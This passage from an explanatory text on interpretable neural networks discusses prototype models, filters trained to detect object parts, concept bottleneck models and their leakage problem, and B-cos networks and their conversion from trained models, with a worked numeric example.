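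The approach has spread in medicine, where the survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) proposes reserving the label "case-based" for prototypes that can be traced to a whole patient example. By that standard, ProtoPNet's patches are only "part-based", although its designers describe its reasoning as case-based.

### Filters, concepts and aligned weights

Other designs make different parts of a network readable. Zhang, Wu and Zhu's *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) does this for the filters of a high convolutional layer. An extra term in the training objective compares each feature map with a set of templates. One template is empty, and the others each have a single peak at one position. The term rewards a filter for producing one compact peak on images of its assigned category and nothing on other images, which encourages it to detect one part of one kind of object. The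 method doesn't need part labels. It does restrict what the filters can represent, since a texture such as grass has no single position. People also still have to look at dataset examples to identify the part a filter detects.

In a concept bottleneck model, every unit of one layer has a name from the start. The network first predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour or beak shape, and a small classifier then uses only those predictions to choose the species. A user can correct a wrong concept and see how the answer changes. The main drawback is having to label the concepts in the training images. Baniecki and Biecek note that later versions generate the list of concepts automatically, which has let them handle ImageNet.

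The known weakness of these models is leakage. Suppose two species both have a red breast, and the network outputs 0.9 for "red breast" on one and 0.8 on the other. The classifier can then tell them apart by a number that appears to express only confidence that the breast is red. Training the network and classifier together encourages this, because the classifier's errors then shape the concept values. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 would prevent this form of leakage, but the classifier would lose any useful information in the exact values. Kim and colleagues cite work by Margeloiu and others showing that learned concepts can fail to match the real-world concepts they are named after.

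B-cos networks, introduced by Böhle, Fritz and Schiele in 2022, change the basic multiplication instead. An ordinary unit computes the weighted sum $w^{\top}x$. A B-cos unit, whose weights have a length of 1, computes

$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; w^{\top} x$$

where cos(*x*, *w*) measures how well the input is aligned with the weights. For an input of (3, 4) and weights of (0.6, 0.8), the alignment is perfect and the output is 5 for any *B*. With weights of (1, 0) the ordinary sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so with *B* = 2 the output drops to 1.8. A unit can therefore respond strongly only if its weights resemble its input, and training pushes them in that direction.

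For any one image, the cosines are fixed, so the whole network reduces to a single table of weights multiplied by the pixels. The contributions add up exactly to the class score. Gradient times input has the same property in a ReLU network without constant terms, but its maps are usually noisy. In a B-cos network, the alignment makes the weights look like parts of the object. Because the explanation is exact for that image, it answers Rudin's first argument. The second still applies in part, because the explanation is still a map of one image, and the next image has a different table.

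B-cos networks originally had to be trained from scratch. In 2024, Arya, Rao and colleagues described in *B-cosification* how to convert a trained network. They switch its layers to the B-cos form and continue training from its existing weights, which takes a fraction of the compute needed to start again. An ordinary layer is essentially the case *B* = 1, so much of what the network has learned carries over.

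Conversion falls between the two approaches because it starts with an existing network, as post hoc methods do, but changes it. Zhou and colleagues did this in 2015 when they replaced the last layers of VGG to obtain class activation maps. A hospital that converted its X-ray classifier would get exact explanations of the new network's predictions but still not know why the old one had made its mistakes.
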